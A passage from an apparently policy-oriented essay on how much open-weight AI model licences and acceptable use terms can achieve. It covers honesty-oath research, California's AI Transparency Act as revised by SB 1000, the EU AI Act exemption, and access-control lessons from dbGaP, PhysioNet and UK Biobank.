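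The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues could not show that any oath worked better than the plain one. The result on trust also seems to conflict with Eigen's, but the messages were different. Eigen's participants saw that somebody already trusted them, whereas people in the tax game had to declare that they wanted to earn trust.

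In the trial, retyping an oath was no better on average than ticking a box, but it did make the most specific oath much more effective. That oath raised compliance by 12.6 points when people typed it out and by 5 points when they ticked a box. People also paid slightly more if they made the oath just before reporting their income than if they made it before the sorting task (87.4 per cent against 85 per cent). Those moments were only minutes apart in the game, whereas Ana may accept the terms months before she has any reason to misuse the model.

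Other research is less encouraging. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven earlier studies and describes the effect of oaths as small. In one of the studies, the oath increased dishonesty. The paper also notes that previous tests of oaths, especially outside the laboratory, had found no evidence that they work.

In a well-known 2012 paper, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. This would have supported the use of gates, where the promise also comes first. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), whose team included all five original researchers, could not reproduce the effect in six new experiments. In 2021 the research-fraud blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had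 fabricated the data from one of the original studies, a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The journal retracted the 2012 paper. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), also on Data Colada, reported signs that a different person had tampered with the data from another of the paper's three studies.

The experiments that have held up tested people who could gain a little money by telling a small lie. Even with the most effective oath, almost one in five participants cheated. A promise may sway someone who is undecided, but a man who wants sexual images of a colleague has a stronger motive and has already ignored her wishes. The findings are more relevant to an engineer who might do something forbidden without much thought, such as connecting a chatbot to a system that gives medical advice. A sentence in the terms about that specific use could remind her that somebody objects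 to it.

### Do the terms need readers at all?

Supporters of the licences can reply that terms may work even if almost nobody who clicks reads them. Company lawyers may read them on everyone's behalf, a few attentive users may be enough to get others to comply, and the terms may give a developer or a hub grounds to act against violations.

The most plausible way for the terms to improve safety is through company lawyers. Ben does not need to know what the licence contains if his employer's legal department has read it and told engineers which models they may use, and for what. Newman and Sawicki point out that even void terms can deter, so a cautious firm might also obey a doubtful one. But the Queen's University audit found many projects without any such legal control, though it did not separate companies from hobbyists. Google and NVIDIA's recent moves to standard or simpler licences are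 consistent with corporate lawyers being wary of custom terms, but the two companies may have had other reasons.

Even if lawyers steer companies away from a model because of its licence, that may not make anyone safer. Suppose an electric company reads Meta's policy, sees the ban on critical infrastructure, and runs its grid software on Gemma 4 instead. The company has obeyed Meta's terms, but a language model is still helping to run the grid. The terms would prevent harm only if the company gave up on using a language model for the grid, or if no comparable model came without such a ban.

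The argument that a few readers are enough to protect everyone else comes from economics. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a competitive seller cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones, so it has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the careful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller earns $30 on each of 1,000 customers, and a better warranty would cost it $1 per customer. If two customers read the terms and leave because the warranty is missing, the seller loses $60 but saves $1,000. The better warranty pays for itself only if at least 34 customers would leave without it.

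Far too few people read the terms to make sellers offer better ones. Schwartz and Wilde illustrated their theory with a market in which a third of buyers were informed, but the share in the browsing data was 0.2 per cent or less. Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost of one real term, maintenance and support, and found that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer it. They thought this would probably hold even with ten to a hundred times as many readers.

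The theory has a further problem with safety terms because it relies on customers who read carefully to protect themselves, but a ban on sexual fakes protects women who are not customers of the model. Users who read the licence and dislike its restrictions have a reason to choose a less restrictive model, so more reading could push developers towards weaker safety terms. Some business customers may prefer a developer that forbids abuse, to protect their own reputation, but Schwartz and Wilde described a different mechanism.

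A few readers can be enough to expose a breach. A handful of people noticed that Cursor's model was built on Kimi and compared the product with the licence. Reuters did much the same with Meta's ban on military use. This works for products and papers that anyone can inspect, and it depends on someone being willing to act on what they find.

The remaining argument is that terms give a developer or a hub grounds to act. It has the most concrete support, though not much. The Heretic project took down its Llama derivatives after Meta's notice. But Hugging Face could remove the altered GLM-5.3 under its own rules, so a hub may not need the developer's terms.

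A notice quoting the terms can also lead people to comply when they have a good legal defence. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers gave people stories in which a seller lied about a product and the buyer signed, without reading it, a contract that contradicted the lie. Respondents without legal training thought the buyer had consented and that courts would enforce the contract as written, while legally trained respondents did not. The fine print also made people less inclined to pursue a complaint. These buyers were giving up their own claims, which is different from giving up a use of a model. Still, someone who receives a letter quoting terms they clicked to accept may well comply without asking whether the terms are binding. But the developer has to find that person first, usually after they have already done what the terms forbade.

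## Laws that give licence terms force

To hold Ana to a safety term, a developer must find out that she broke it, prove that she agreed to it and pay for a lawsuit that may recover only one dollar in damages. A legislature can remove some of these obstacles. It can require developers to put a term in their licences, but the user's duty is then still only contractual. Or it can impose the duty on the user directly, so that a government lawyer can enforce it without proving that the user agreed to it or that the violation caused a loss.

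US health privacy rules first made hospitals write privacy duties into their contracts with outside firms that handle patient records, such as billing companies. Regulators could not penalise those firms directly until Congress gave them that power in 2009. California has made a similar change to its AI Transparency Act, and the version that relied on contracts was in force for less than two months.

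### The contract that California first required

California passed SB 942 in 2024. It requires AI developers to put hidden, machine-readable information into the images, video and audio their systems produce. The information identifies the developer and the system. The requirement does not cover text.

The 2024 text, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, relied on the developer's licence to stop other companies from switching off the marking.

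A second law, AB 853, delayed the Act's start to 2 August 2026. By then the legislature was working on a third, SB 1000. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) described new licensing language meant to fit "common licensing practices". Developers would only have to act against licensees they could identify, and would not have to monitor anyone. But the draft required them to write compliance into the licence and to terminate it after a breach.

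GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. They also thought revocation unnecessary because the Act already covers people who modify a system and offer it to the public.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, the group that sued Vizio, disputed this. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026), he pointed out that the MIT licence lets people who redistribute software add their own terms. The GPL already ends for anyone who breaks it, and it forbids people to distribute the software if another legal duty conflicts with the licence. He also argued that the AI systems in wide use are not open source.

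Kühn is right that a developer could add a marking term to its next release. But that release would no longer come under the plain MIT licence, and the new term would not affect copies already in circulation. His last point applies better to services that run on a company's servers than to downloads. Black Forest Labs released its image model FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0, whose text calls the licence irrevocable.

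WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, wanted to keep mandatory termination. It argued that nothing else can stop a licensee from carrying on after stripping out the marking. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the law to put duties directly on licensees instead of making developers police them.

### The law since 30 September 2026

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, no longer requires any particular licence term. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the change as a move from revoking licences to notice, repair and reporting.

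| | 2 August to 30 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose system has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California | Anyone whose system is publicly accessible in California |
| Duty when licensing the system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marking ability | Tell the licensee about its obligations under the Act |
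| Duty on learning that a licensee removed the marking | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, either terminate the licence or send a notice |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence | After a notice, repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |
| Sanction for the licensee | Injunction and legal fees | Civil penalty of $5,000 and legal fees |

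If a licensee does not report back, or reports that it has taken neither of the required steps, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General. The developer has to act only on what it knows, and the Act does not require it to investigate.

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Act gives no such right to a developer or to a person shown in an unmarked image. Each day a developer is in violation counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored the marking rule for 30 days could owe $150,000. The daily rule does not mention licensees.

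The Act exempts video games that contain no user-made content. Until 2029 it also exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. A developer that falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

No public authority is known to have sued under the Act by early December 2026. SB 1000 ended any earlier suit over conduct that the new text allows. For example, a court could not continue a case against a developer for failing to revoke a licence in September if the developer had done everything the new rules require.

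### Which of the three is a licensee?

Suppose Ana's company is in California and the image model she downloaded marks its output. If she uses it to make a sexual image of a colleague and leaves the marking on, she has not broken this Act, because it does not regulate what an image shows. The Act adds public enforcement for one safeguard, the marking, and does not change the legal force of the other terms in an acceptable use policy.

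Suppose Ana deletes the part of the program that adds the marking. The Act does not define "third-party licensee", but the term plainly fits someone who accepted a licence at a gate, or the company she accepted it for. The developer can identify her because it has her name and email address from the gate. It would have 72 hours from learning of the change to send a notice. The company would then have 96 hours from receiving the notice to restore the marking or stop using the model, and to report what it had done. Until the notice arrives, the Act does not require the company, as a licensee, to keep the marking.

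If the company puts the altered model into a photo editor that it sells to the public, it probably "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system and so becomes a covered developer itself. It must then include the marking from the first day, and each day it fails to do so is a separate violation, whether or not anyone at the company clicked to accept a licence.

Ben's position depends on Ana's authority to accept the licence for the company. If she accepted it for the company, the company is the licensee and has to deal with his unmarked copy too. If she accepted it only for herself, a notice to the company may have no legal effect, though its lawyers would be unwise to ignore it.

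Whether Chloe is a licensee depends on the wording of the licence. The MIT licence grants permission to "any person obtaining a copy", so she is a licensee without clicking anything. The Llama licence is less clear about someone who never received it. In practice the answer hardly matters, because the developer does not know she exists and cannot send her a notice. She also runs the model only at home, so she is not offering a system to the public. She may not know that the marking is missing, since a compressed copy often runs on a different program, which may never have added it.

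The stranger who uploaded that copy faces more legal risk. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so a person who publishes an altered image model that Californians can download may well count as a covered developer.

An unmarked image is also poor evidence of a breach. WITNESS explains that Content Credentials, the main technology for recording an image's origin, are tied to the exact contents of the file, so cropping the image or saving it in another format breaks them. A developer that finds an unmarked image online therefore cannot tell from that alone whether a licensee altered the system, or which licensee did.

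The marking must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This is a problem for every open-weight image model, because anyone who has the weights can change the program that adds the marking or retrain the model. The Act requires marking only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and a court could read those words as excusing open-weight developers from a standard they cannot meet. Otherwise, very few open image models could lawfully be offered to Californians.

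### Does the duty need a valid licence?

Henderson and Lemley objected that the 2024 version relied on contracts that courts had not tested. The statute itself imposed the duty to stop using the system, whether or not the developer held a copyright, but the duty began only after the developer had revoked the licence. A licensee with an irrevocable licence could have argued that the developer had not validly revoked it, so the duty had never begun.

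SB 1000 mostly removes this problem, because a notice now triggers the duty and a developer can send one under any licence. A licensee might still argue that permission to use uncopyrighted model weights is not a licence, so nobody can be a licensee of them. A court would probably give "licence" its everyday meaning, since the Act would otherwise not cover the systems it is meant to regulate.

The objection still has some force when the developer terminates the licence instead of sending a notice. The duties to repair or stop, and to report, apply to a licensee that "receives a notice". The June draft separately ordered a licensee to stop after termination, but the final text does not. A developer that ends Ana's licence therefore appears to have met its own obligation, and she has only whatever duty contract or copyright law gives her. Prosecutors could argue that a termination letter is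 itself a notice. If that argument fails, termination is the weaker option and also spares the developer a report to the Attorney General.

### Model hubs from January 2027

From 1 January 2027 the Act will also apply to hosting platforms. Under AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required markings. A hosting platform is any website or application that offers source code or model weights for download by California residents. There is no minimum size, so the definition includes a university's server as well as Hugging Face.

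This duty does not depend on any licence, so it could affect Chloe's download even though the developer cannot. If the developer told Hugging Face that the stranger's copy produced unmarked images, Hugging Face would have the knowledge the rule requires, and leaving the copy up could cost it $5,000. It could remove the page without identifying Chloe or the stranger. The rule would not affect files shared by torrent, with no website hosting the weights.

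The rule may also cover much more than deliberate removals. Many older image models never marked their output, and a hub that knows this about a model may have to stop offering it in California. Prosecutors may not want to enforce it that broadly, but a cautious hub could start blocking models or demanding assurances from everyone who uploads one.

### The opposite pressure in Europe

The first version of California's law required developers to add a restriction to their licences, whereas the EU's AI Act reduces some developers' duties if they leave restrictions out. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act lifts these duties if the company publishes the weights, with information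 about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share the model.

The developer must still have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", so it does not help the developers of the most powerful models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk.

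Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistributing the model, restricts companies with more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Llama's licence appears not to qualify, regardless of its use policy, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence.

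Under the guidelines, a licence can still qualify for the exemption if it restricts use in areas that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Developers can also run reasonable security checks before a download, such as verifying users, without losing the exemption.

A ban on sexual images of real people should meet that test, since it protects privacy and dignity. Meta's ban on running critical infrastructure might also pass on its own. A long list of forbidden uses is riskier, because one badly drafted entry could disqualify the whole licence. NVIDIA's old guardrail clause is harder to classify, since it limits how people change the model, while the allowance concerns how they use it.

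The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the exemption reduces a developer's paperwork but does not free it from regulation. Still, a company lawyer now has one more reason to choose Apache 2.0 over a custom licence with safety terms. The advantage is greatest for smaller models, which are the easiest for someone like Chloe to run at home.

The EU's AI Act places the duty to mark synthetic content directly on suppliers of the systems that generate it, rather than relying on licences, and it does not exempt open-source systems. According to GitHub, the EU's code of practice on transparency allows open-source developers to contribute downstream by describing good practice in their documentation. The coalition asked California to copy this approach, and SB 1000's duty to inform licensees is fairly close to it.

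### Approving the licence or banning the harm

Government approval of a model's licence before release, an option in the NTIA's 2024 report, would partly answer Henderson and Lemley's complaint that companies write safety terms alone. An agency could insist on a clear click-to-accept gate, a ban on removing safeguards, and a clause letting injured people sue. But its approval would not make Chloe a party to the contract or create a copyright in the weights. The NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict their release for now.

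Henderson and Lemley would rather have lawmakers ban the harmful conduct itself. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It applies equally to Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a prosecutor does not need to know which model made the picture or how the defendant got that model. San Francisco could sue the nudifier sites for the same reason. But the Act covers publication, so if Ana makes an image and keeps it to herself, the Act does not forbid that, though her promise to the developer may.

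Statutes also have legal weaknesses. California passed three laws on AI and election deepfakes in 2024, and lawsuits have blocked two of them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Henderson and Lemley point out that a private contract may restrict speech that lawmakers cannot ban, but a developer would struggle to enforce such a term against anyone but Ana.

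## Designs that would make acceptance mean more

Developers can strengthen their terms without waiting for legislators. From the easiest option to the most restrictive, they can write a clearer form for Ana to fill in, check who is signing, make the terms stay attached to copies, or keep the model on their own servers. One ungated copy is enough to put somebody in Chloe's position, so a developer should ask how each option would have affected her.

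### A clearer form

PhysioNet, a website managed at MIT, shares hospital patients' data with researchers. Its agreement for restricted data has ten items and fewer than 250 words, about a tenth the length of the average software licence that Marotta-Wurgler studied. Most of the items are plain promises, such as "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else".

The developer of Ana's image model could put its most important duties in the same form, each with its own tick box:

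- I will not make sexual images of real people without their consent.
- I will not give anyone the model without these terms.
- If I remove a safeguard, I will replace it with one that suits my use.

The full licence could stay behind a link. Hugging Face's forms already allow such tick boxes, so this would take an afternoon. It would largely settle whether Ana had notice of those three duties. It might also influence her a little, since oaths that named a specific act did best in the honesty trial. However, nobody has tested such promises on people downloading models.

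Asking users to type their purpose would help in a different way. If Ana writes "retouching product photos" and then makes nudes, the developer doesn't have to argue about what a long list of forbidden uses means. If she lied from the start, the developer may also have a claim for misrepresentation. Users who sign PhysioNet's agreement promise to state a general purpose and to use the data only for scientific research.

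A developer could also require a short test. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) now makes researchers pass one before they can open some of its most sensitive data. A model hub can do this too. One gated dataset on Hugging Face requires a link to a verified certificate from the same course that PhysioNet uses. But developers can be as careless with these forms as users are. The same gate makes users promise not to harm human subjects with "the model", although the download is a dataset. The sentence is identical to Hugging Face's sample message, so whoever set up the gate probably pasted it in without adapting it.

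A test at least shows that the person at the keyboard saw the rule once. That evidence is weaker now that Ana can have an AI agent fill in the form and answer the questions.

The developer should also keep a record of the wording Ana accepted, because Hugging Face's report of requests leaves it out. A simple fix would be to put a version number in the tick box label. A hash would be more exact. It is a short code computed from the licence text, and it changes if anyone alters a single letter. The developer could print the hash on the form and store the matching text.

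The form takes each user a few minutes and interrupts any automated set-up. Some users will give up and choose a model with a shorter form. Chloe never sees the form, so none of this affects her.

### Checks on who is signing

The developer can strengthen the gate by checking who Ana is and whether she can commit her employer. It would switch to manual approval, ask for evidence of her job, and get a signature from someone with authority to bind the company. That would settle most of the doubts about Ben.

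Biomedical researchers have worked with such gates for nearly two decades. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, applicants submit information about themselves and their research, and staff contact a reference they name. Applicants also take a free course on research with human data before signing the agreement. Every user has to do this separately, so a lecturer with access cannot pass the data to a class. Approval typically takes one to two weeks, but when applications piled up in April 2022, PhysioNet (2022) warned of waits of up to 45 days.

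Access to the NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) also involves the researcher's employer. A researcher describes a project, and a committee checks it against what the study's participants consented to. The resulting agreement covers the researcher and the institution, and an official with legal authority to bind the institution signs off. Researchers may use the data only for the project they described and may not share it with anyone outside the request. They must report any violation within 24 hours and reapply every year.

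By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1 per cent, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (NIH, 2018) shows that many of the 38 were mistakes by NIH or by the scientists who had supplied the data. In one, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval. Researchers who went beyond their stated project usually lost access for three or six months. After one such case, NIH recommended training for the official who had signed for the institution.

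*Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 40 more confirmed violations over the following six years, up to May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite the database in a publication. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and seven were security breaches such as a compromised server. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and often imposed none on researchers who reported themselves and quickly fixed the problem.

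These counts include only the violations NIH learned of, through yearly renewals, researchers who reported themselves and whistleblowers. NIH does not audit security measures unless it already suspects a problem, and GAO warned that NIH may be missing other violations. The true rate is therefore unknown, but a developer with an ordinary click-through gate has no count at all.

The agreement had its greatest effect on Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University. Judge White (2025), in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, recounts that he obtained data on the development of about 10,000 young people in Philadelphia. He had proposed to study differences between the sexes and, in a later request, mental health. In 2019 he and three co-authors published a paper that offered genetics as a partial explanation for racial gaps in intelligence scores. NIH found that he had done research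 he had not described, uploaded data to an unapproved online service and failed to report the paper. It barred him for three years, which the university's provost called the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher. The university dismissed him, and in November 2025 the Sixth Circuit rejected his claim that it had done so to punish him for his views.

Nobody had to prove a financial loss to impose any of this. NIH controlled data that Pesta wanted in the future, and his employer, which had accepted the same agreement, controlled his job. A developer would gain similar leverage if Ana's company were a party to its terms, because a company responsible for a breach has a reason to discipline the employee who caused it.

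The same case shows how far a determined applicant can get. In *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*, McIntire (2026) reported for the New York Times that a collaborator, John Fuerst, had described the proposal on sex differences in an email as "a sneaky way" to get the data. While NIH was still investigating Pesta over the Philadelphia study, it approved his request for data from a second one, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. Ineligible members of his circle then used that data in at least 16 papers. The ABCD Study's organisers stress in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* that Pesta published none of these himself. He had shared the data in breach of his agreement, and the recipient published.

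That recipient was in a position like Chloe's, except that he knew about the rules. Fuerst had no post at the university to lose, and according to White's opinion, he apparently still had data from the Philadelphia study and refused to destroy it.

Promises to delete a file are hard to check even when an institution has signed them. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million British volunteers, let researchers download data for years on condition that they deleted it when their projects ended. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, a post by the campaign group medConfidential, quotes the charity's own figures, which show that about 700 of some 1,500 institutions had failed to confirm deletion. In August 2026 UK Biobank was preparing to pay two outside firms to report on the matter. If Meta ended users' Llama licences, it would have no better way of checking that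 they had deleted the model.

Scale is a further obstacle for popular models. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year. If each took ten minutes to review (a figure assumed for illustration), the work would occupy four or five people full-time. At that rate, a model with a million applicants would need more than 90. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so a developer that wants a company's signature has to collect it elsewhere and then admit named accounts, which it can do with a script. Meta used a separate website in this way when it first released Llama 2. Approval from the developer does not always unlock the files on Hugging Face. In Shao's *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, an academic user reports having Meta's approval and still finding the files locked.

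Identity checks work best when the developer knows nearly everyone who should have the model, as with a voice generator for a few dozen laboratories, and when those people have careers or contracts to protect. The checks can also delay the first leak. After a leak, companies that need a documented right to use the model still have to pass the checks, but others can download the leaked copy without applying.

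### What the checks cost honest users

The most visible drawback is the wait. Intel tells its users to expect approval for a gated Llama model within one working day, which few people would mind. Security conditions can cause much longer interruptions. In October 2025 a medical school in North Carolina paused its researchers' access to dbGaP because its systems did not yet meet NIH's new standards, which consist of 110 controls according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist in Kentucky whose group lost access to the ABCD data for two months. He had planned to use only brain scans and questionnaires, not the genetic data that the rules were meant to protect.

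Refusal is worse than delay, particularly without a reason. On Hugging Face, a developer can explain a rejection in up to 200 characters but doesn't have to, and only the developer can reopen the request. In hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology who was refused an image model for robotics research asks Meta whether more information would help. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, another member explains that Hugging Face does not intervene in such decisions and that other copies are available "if you look for them". The refused user is therefore inconvenienced but can still get the model.

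Some gates exclude people because of where they work. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. The committees had been approving those requests at about the same rate as everyone else's, around 78 per cent, and NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved these countries. NIH defended the ban partly by saying it lacked the staff to review more than 2,500 such requests a year. It had some reason to worry, since McIntire reports that a researcher in China obtained the ABCD data in 2024 by faking a post at an American university. But a blanket ban keeps out honest scientists with real posts and may still let in someone willing to fake one.

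Open-source advocates object to the gate itself. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects licences that depend on a particular kind of interface. According to its notes, the rule is aimed at licences that require an explicit act of assent, because that requirement hinders mirroring and bulk copying. A mirror that shows every visitor a form cannot serve automated downloads in the usual way. The advocates' larger objection is that forms designed for institutions are hardest for hobbyists, students without a university address and small firms in poor countries.

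Strict gates also raise privacy concerns because developers collect names, employers and intended uses. A start-up may have to describe its next product to Meta, a potential competitor, and a journalist studying abusive images may have to disclose that work under their own name.

Researchers also worry that a company will use the gate to decide which critics can get its model. Manual approval would add to the chilling effect that Henderson and Lemley fear, because a scientist who wants to show how easily users can remove a model's refusals would need permission from the company the results might embarrass.

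Developers could address much of this while keeping access controls. They could give reasons for refusals, decide within a fixed time, let an outside body hold the records and hear appeals, and write an exception for good-faith testing into the terms. Supporters of controlled access can also point to the ABCD Study, which counts more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles based on its data, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. One researcher who responded to an NIH consultation, in *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, thought dbGaP had had far less impact than it could have because of its "cumbersome process".

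Medical data is also an imperfect comparison, because patients gave it on the understanding that researchers would protect it, and there is often no substitute for it. A user whom Meta turns away can download Gemma 4 with no safety terms. Strict checks are therefore hard to justify unless the model can do something harmful that freely available models cannot.

### Terms that travel with the file

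Chloe's copy came with no terms, so the developer could next make the terms harder to separate from the model. GGUF files, the usual format for running models at home, can store the full text of a licence as well as its name. A program could display the terms the first time it opens the file and wait for the user to accept them.

This would fix the lack of notice only while the field survives, and anyone who can convert a model can also delete the field. The makers of the programs would also have to add the screen, and volunteers who write free software have little reason to. American copyright law forbids removing the terms of use attached to a copyrighted work when the person knows that this will assist infringement, but that rule applies only if copyright protects the weights. If it doesn't, Chloe could also decline the terms and use the file anyway.

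A hub could go further by making copies of a gated model inherit its gate. Hugging Face already lets a developer put one gate over a whole collection of its own models. It could also add the original gate automatically whenever someone else uploads a modified or compressed copy. Chloe would then have seen a form before she could download the stranger's file.

Chloe's click could form a contract with the developer if the form named the developer as the other party. She would get the file in exchange for her promise, and American contract law generally allows the file to come from someone other than the developer, here the uploader or the hub. English law normally requires whoever wants to enforce the promise to have provided something in exchange for it, so there the terms should instead state that the developer may enforce Chloe's promise to the uploader, which the 1999 Act on third-party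 rights allows.

The hub would need to know which uploads descend from which models. Many uploaders declare this voluntarily, but the stranger who stripped out the licence might not. Software could compare the numbers in the files to detect this, because compression rounds them without changing the overall pattern, though heavy retraining would make a match less certain. The hub would have to handle disputes over false matches and would in effect enforce every developer's terms. Some users would move to other sites, as the Heretic project prepared to do after Meta's notice. Inherited gates would therefore reach people like Chloe, who took the first copy she found, but not anyone looking for a way round them.

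Developers could also make copies traceable. UK Biobank gives each research project its own set of codes instead of participants' names. In April 2026 an anonymous email alerted the charity that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for private sellers. UK Biobank (2026) found three suspicious listings and used the codes in screenshots and samples to link each to a hospital's approved project. The method was fallible, since for one listing the codes in a screenshot pointed to one hospital, while the dataset the seller supplied had gone to another.

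A model developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the weights that differ for each recipient, so that a stray copy would show whose download it came from. That would make Ana more careful about where she saved the file, and it would give the developer somebody to pursue if the model leaked. But every user would need a separate file, and a hub that serves the same file to millions is not set up for that. Two recipients could also find the marks by comparing their copies, and compression or retraining might erase them. If Chloe got a copy of Ana's file, the marks would identify only Ana.

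The remaining changes are to the terms themselves. A licence could let anyone depicted in a forbidden image enforce the ban against the user who made it. Ana's colleague would then have her own contract claim, and because the injury is hers, she would avoid the developer's difficulty in proving a loss. Courts usually refuse damages for distress in contract cases, but American law makes an exception where serious distress was a particularly likely result of the breach. A ban written to protect people from sexual fakes seems a good candidate for that exception.

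The licence could also fix a sum payable to the injured person. A judge could more easily accept $5,000 as a fair estimate of her injury than of the developer's. For harms without an identifiable victim, the licence could let a nonprofit steward sue, as the Software Freedom Conservancy does to enforce open-source licences. A steward would have no loss of its own, so it would mainly seek court orders to stop the breach.

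These clauses are easy to write, but they would make some users nervous. A company's lawyers may accept a duty to Meta, which rarely sues, but refuse one to every stranger whose face might appear in a picture. Courts have not tested such clauses in model licences. They could bind Chloe only if combined with an inherited gate or another fresh act of acceptance.

### Keeping the weights

The surest way to keep the model from Chloe is not to release the file. With hosted access, which Shevlane proposed, the developer can refuse requests, keep a log and close accounts without relying on copyright or going to court. Chloe could open an account, but she would have to click to accept the terms, and the developer could see what she asked for.

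Medical databases have moved in the same direction. The NIH-supported All of Us programme requires researchers to analyse its genetic data on a cloud platform instead of downloading it. The programme audits users at random, and the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Since 2024 UK Biobank has also made most researchers work on its own platform.

The data on Xianyu came from that platform, so hosting did not prevent the breach. Researchers could still download their results, and no system checked whether a results file contained individual participants' records. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but its independent adviser noted that UK Biobank might never have noticed the breach without the anonymous email. The hospitals had signed contracts. In two of the three cases, the hospital's lead researcher reported that someone outside the project had used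 a registered colleague's login. Ben could borrow Ana's account on a hosted image service in the same way.

UK Biobank responded by closing the platform to everyone. On 23 April 2026 it emailed 28,582 researchers to say their access had stopped, and it ended analyses that were still running. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and funded projects at risk. In *A message to our participants*, Collins announced limits on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of all exports. An automated check on exports is due in early 2027. Thousands of people lost their tools because of a few others' misconduct, which is a risk of depending on one host.

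Hosting an AI model safely is harder in one respect than hosting medical records, because UK Biobank has to stop records from leaving, while a model's output is supposed to reach the user. If Ana's request for a fake nude gets past the filter, closing her account the next day will not remove the picture from her phone. Hosting also does not completely protect the model itself. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers have copied much of a hosted model's ability by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

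These designs burden people with good reasons to want the file. Scientists who study how a model works internally need the weights, and a hospital may need to run a model itself because it cannot send patients' records to an outside company. PhysioNet requires training, references and signatures before it shares its own records. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends that researchers analyse those records with models on their own machines, because PhysioNet cannot verify what outside services do with the data. That recommendation depends on other people publishing their model weights.

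Developers can partly answer the objection by giving approved researchers the weights and everyone else an account, as Meta did in a limited way when it shared Audiobox only with selected researchers. Any approved copy could then leak, which is how the restricted release of LLaMA ended. Hosting also controls only the developer's own model. If another company publishes one that is nearly as good under Apache 2.0, Chloe can download that instead. Hosted access therefore protects people from misuse only while the hosted model can do something dangerous that no open model can.
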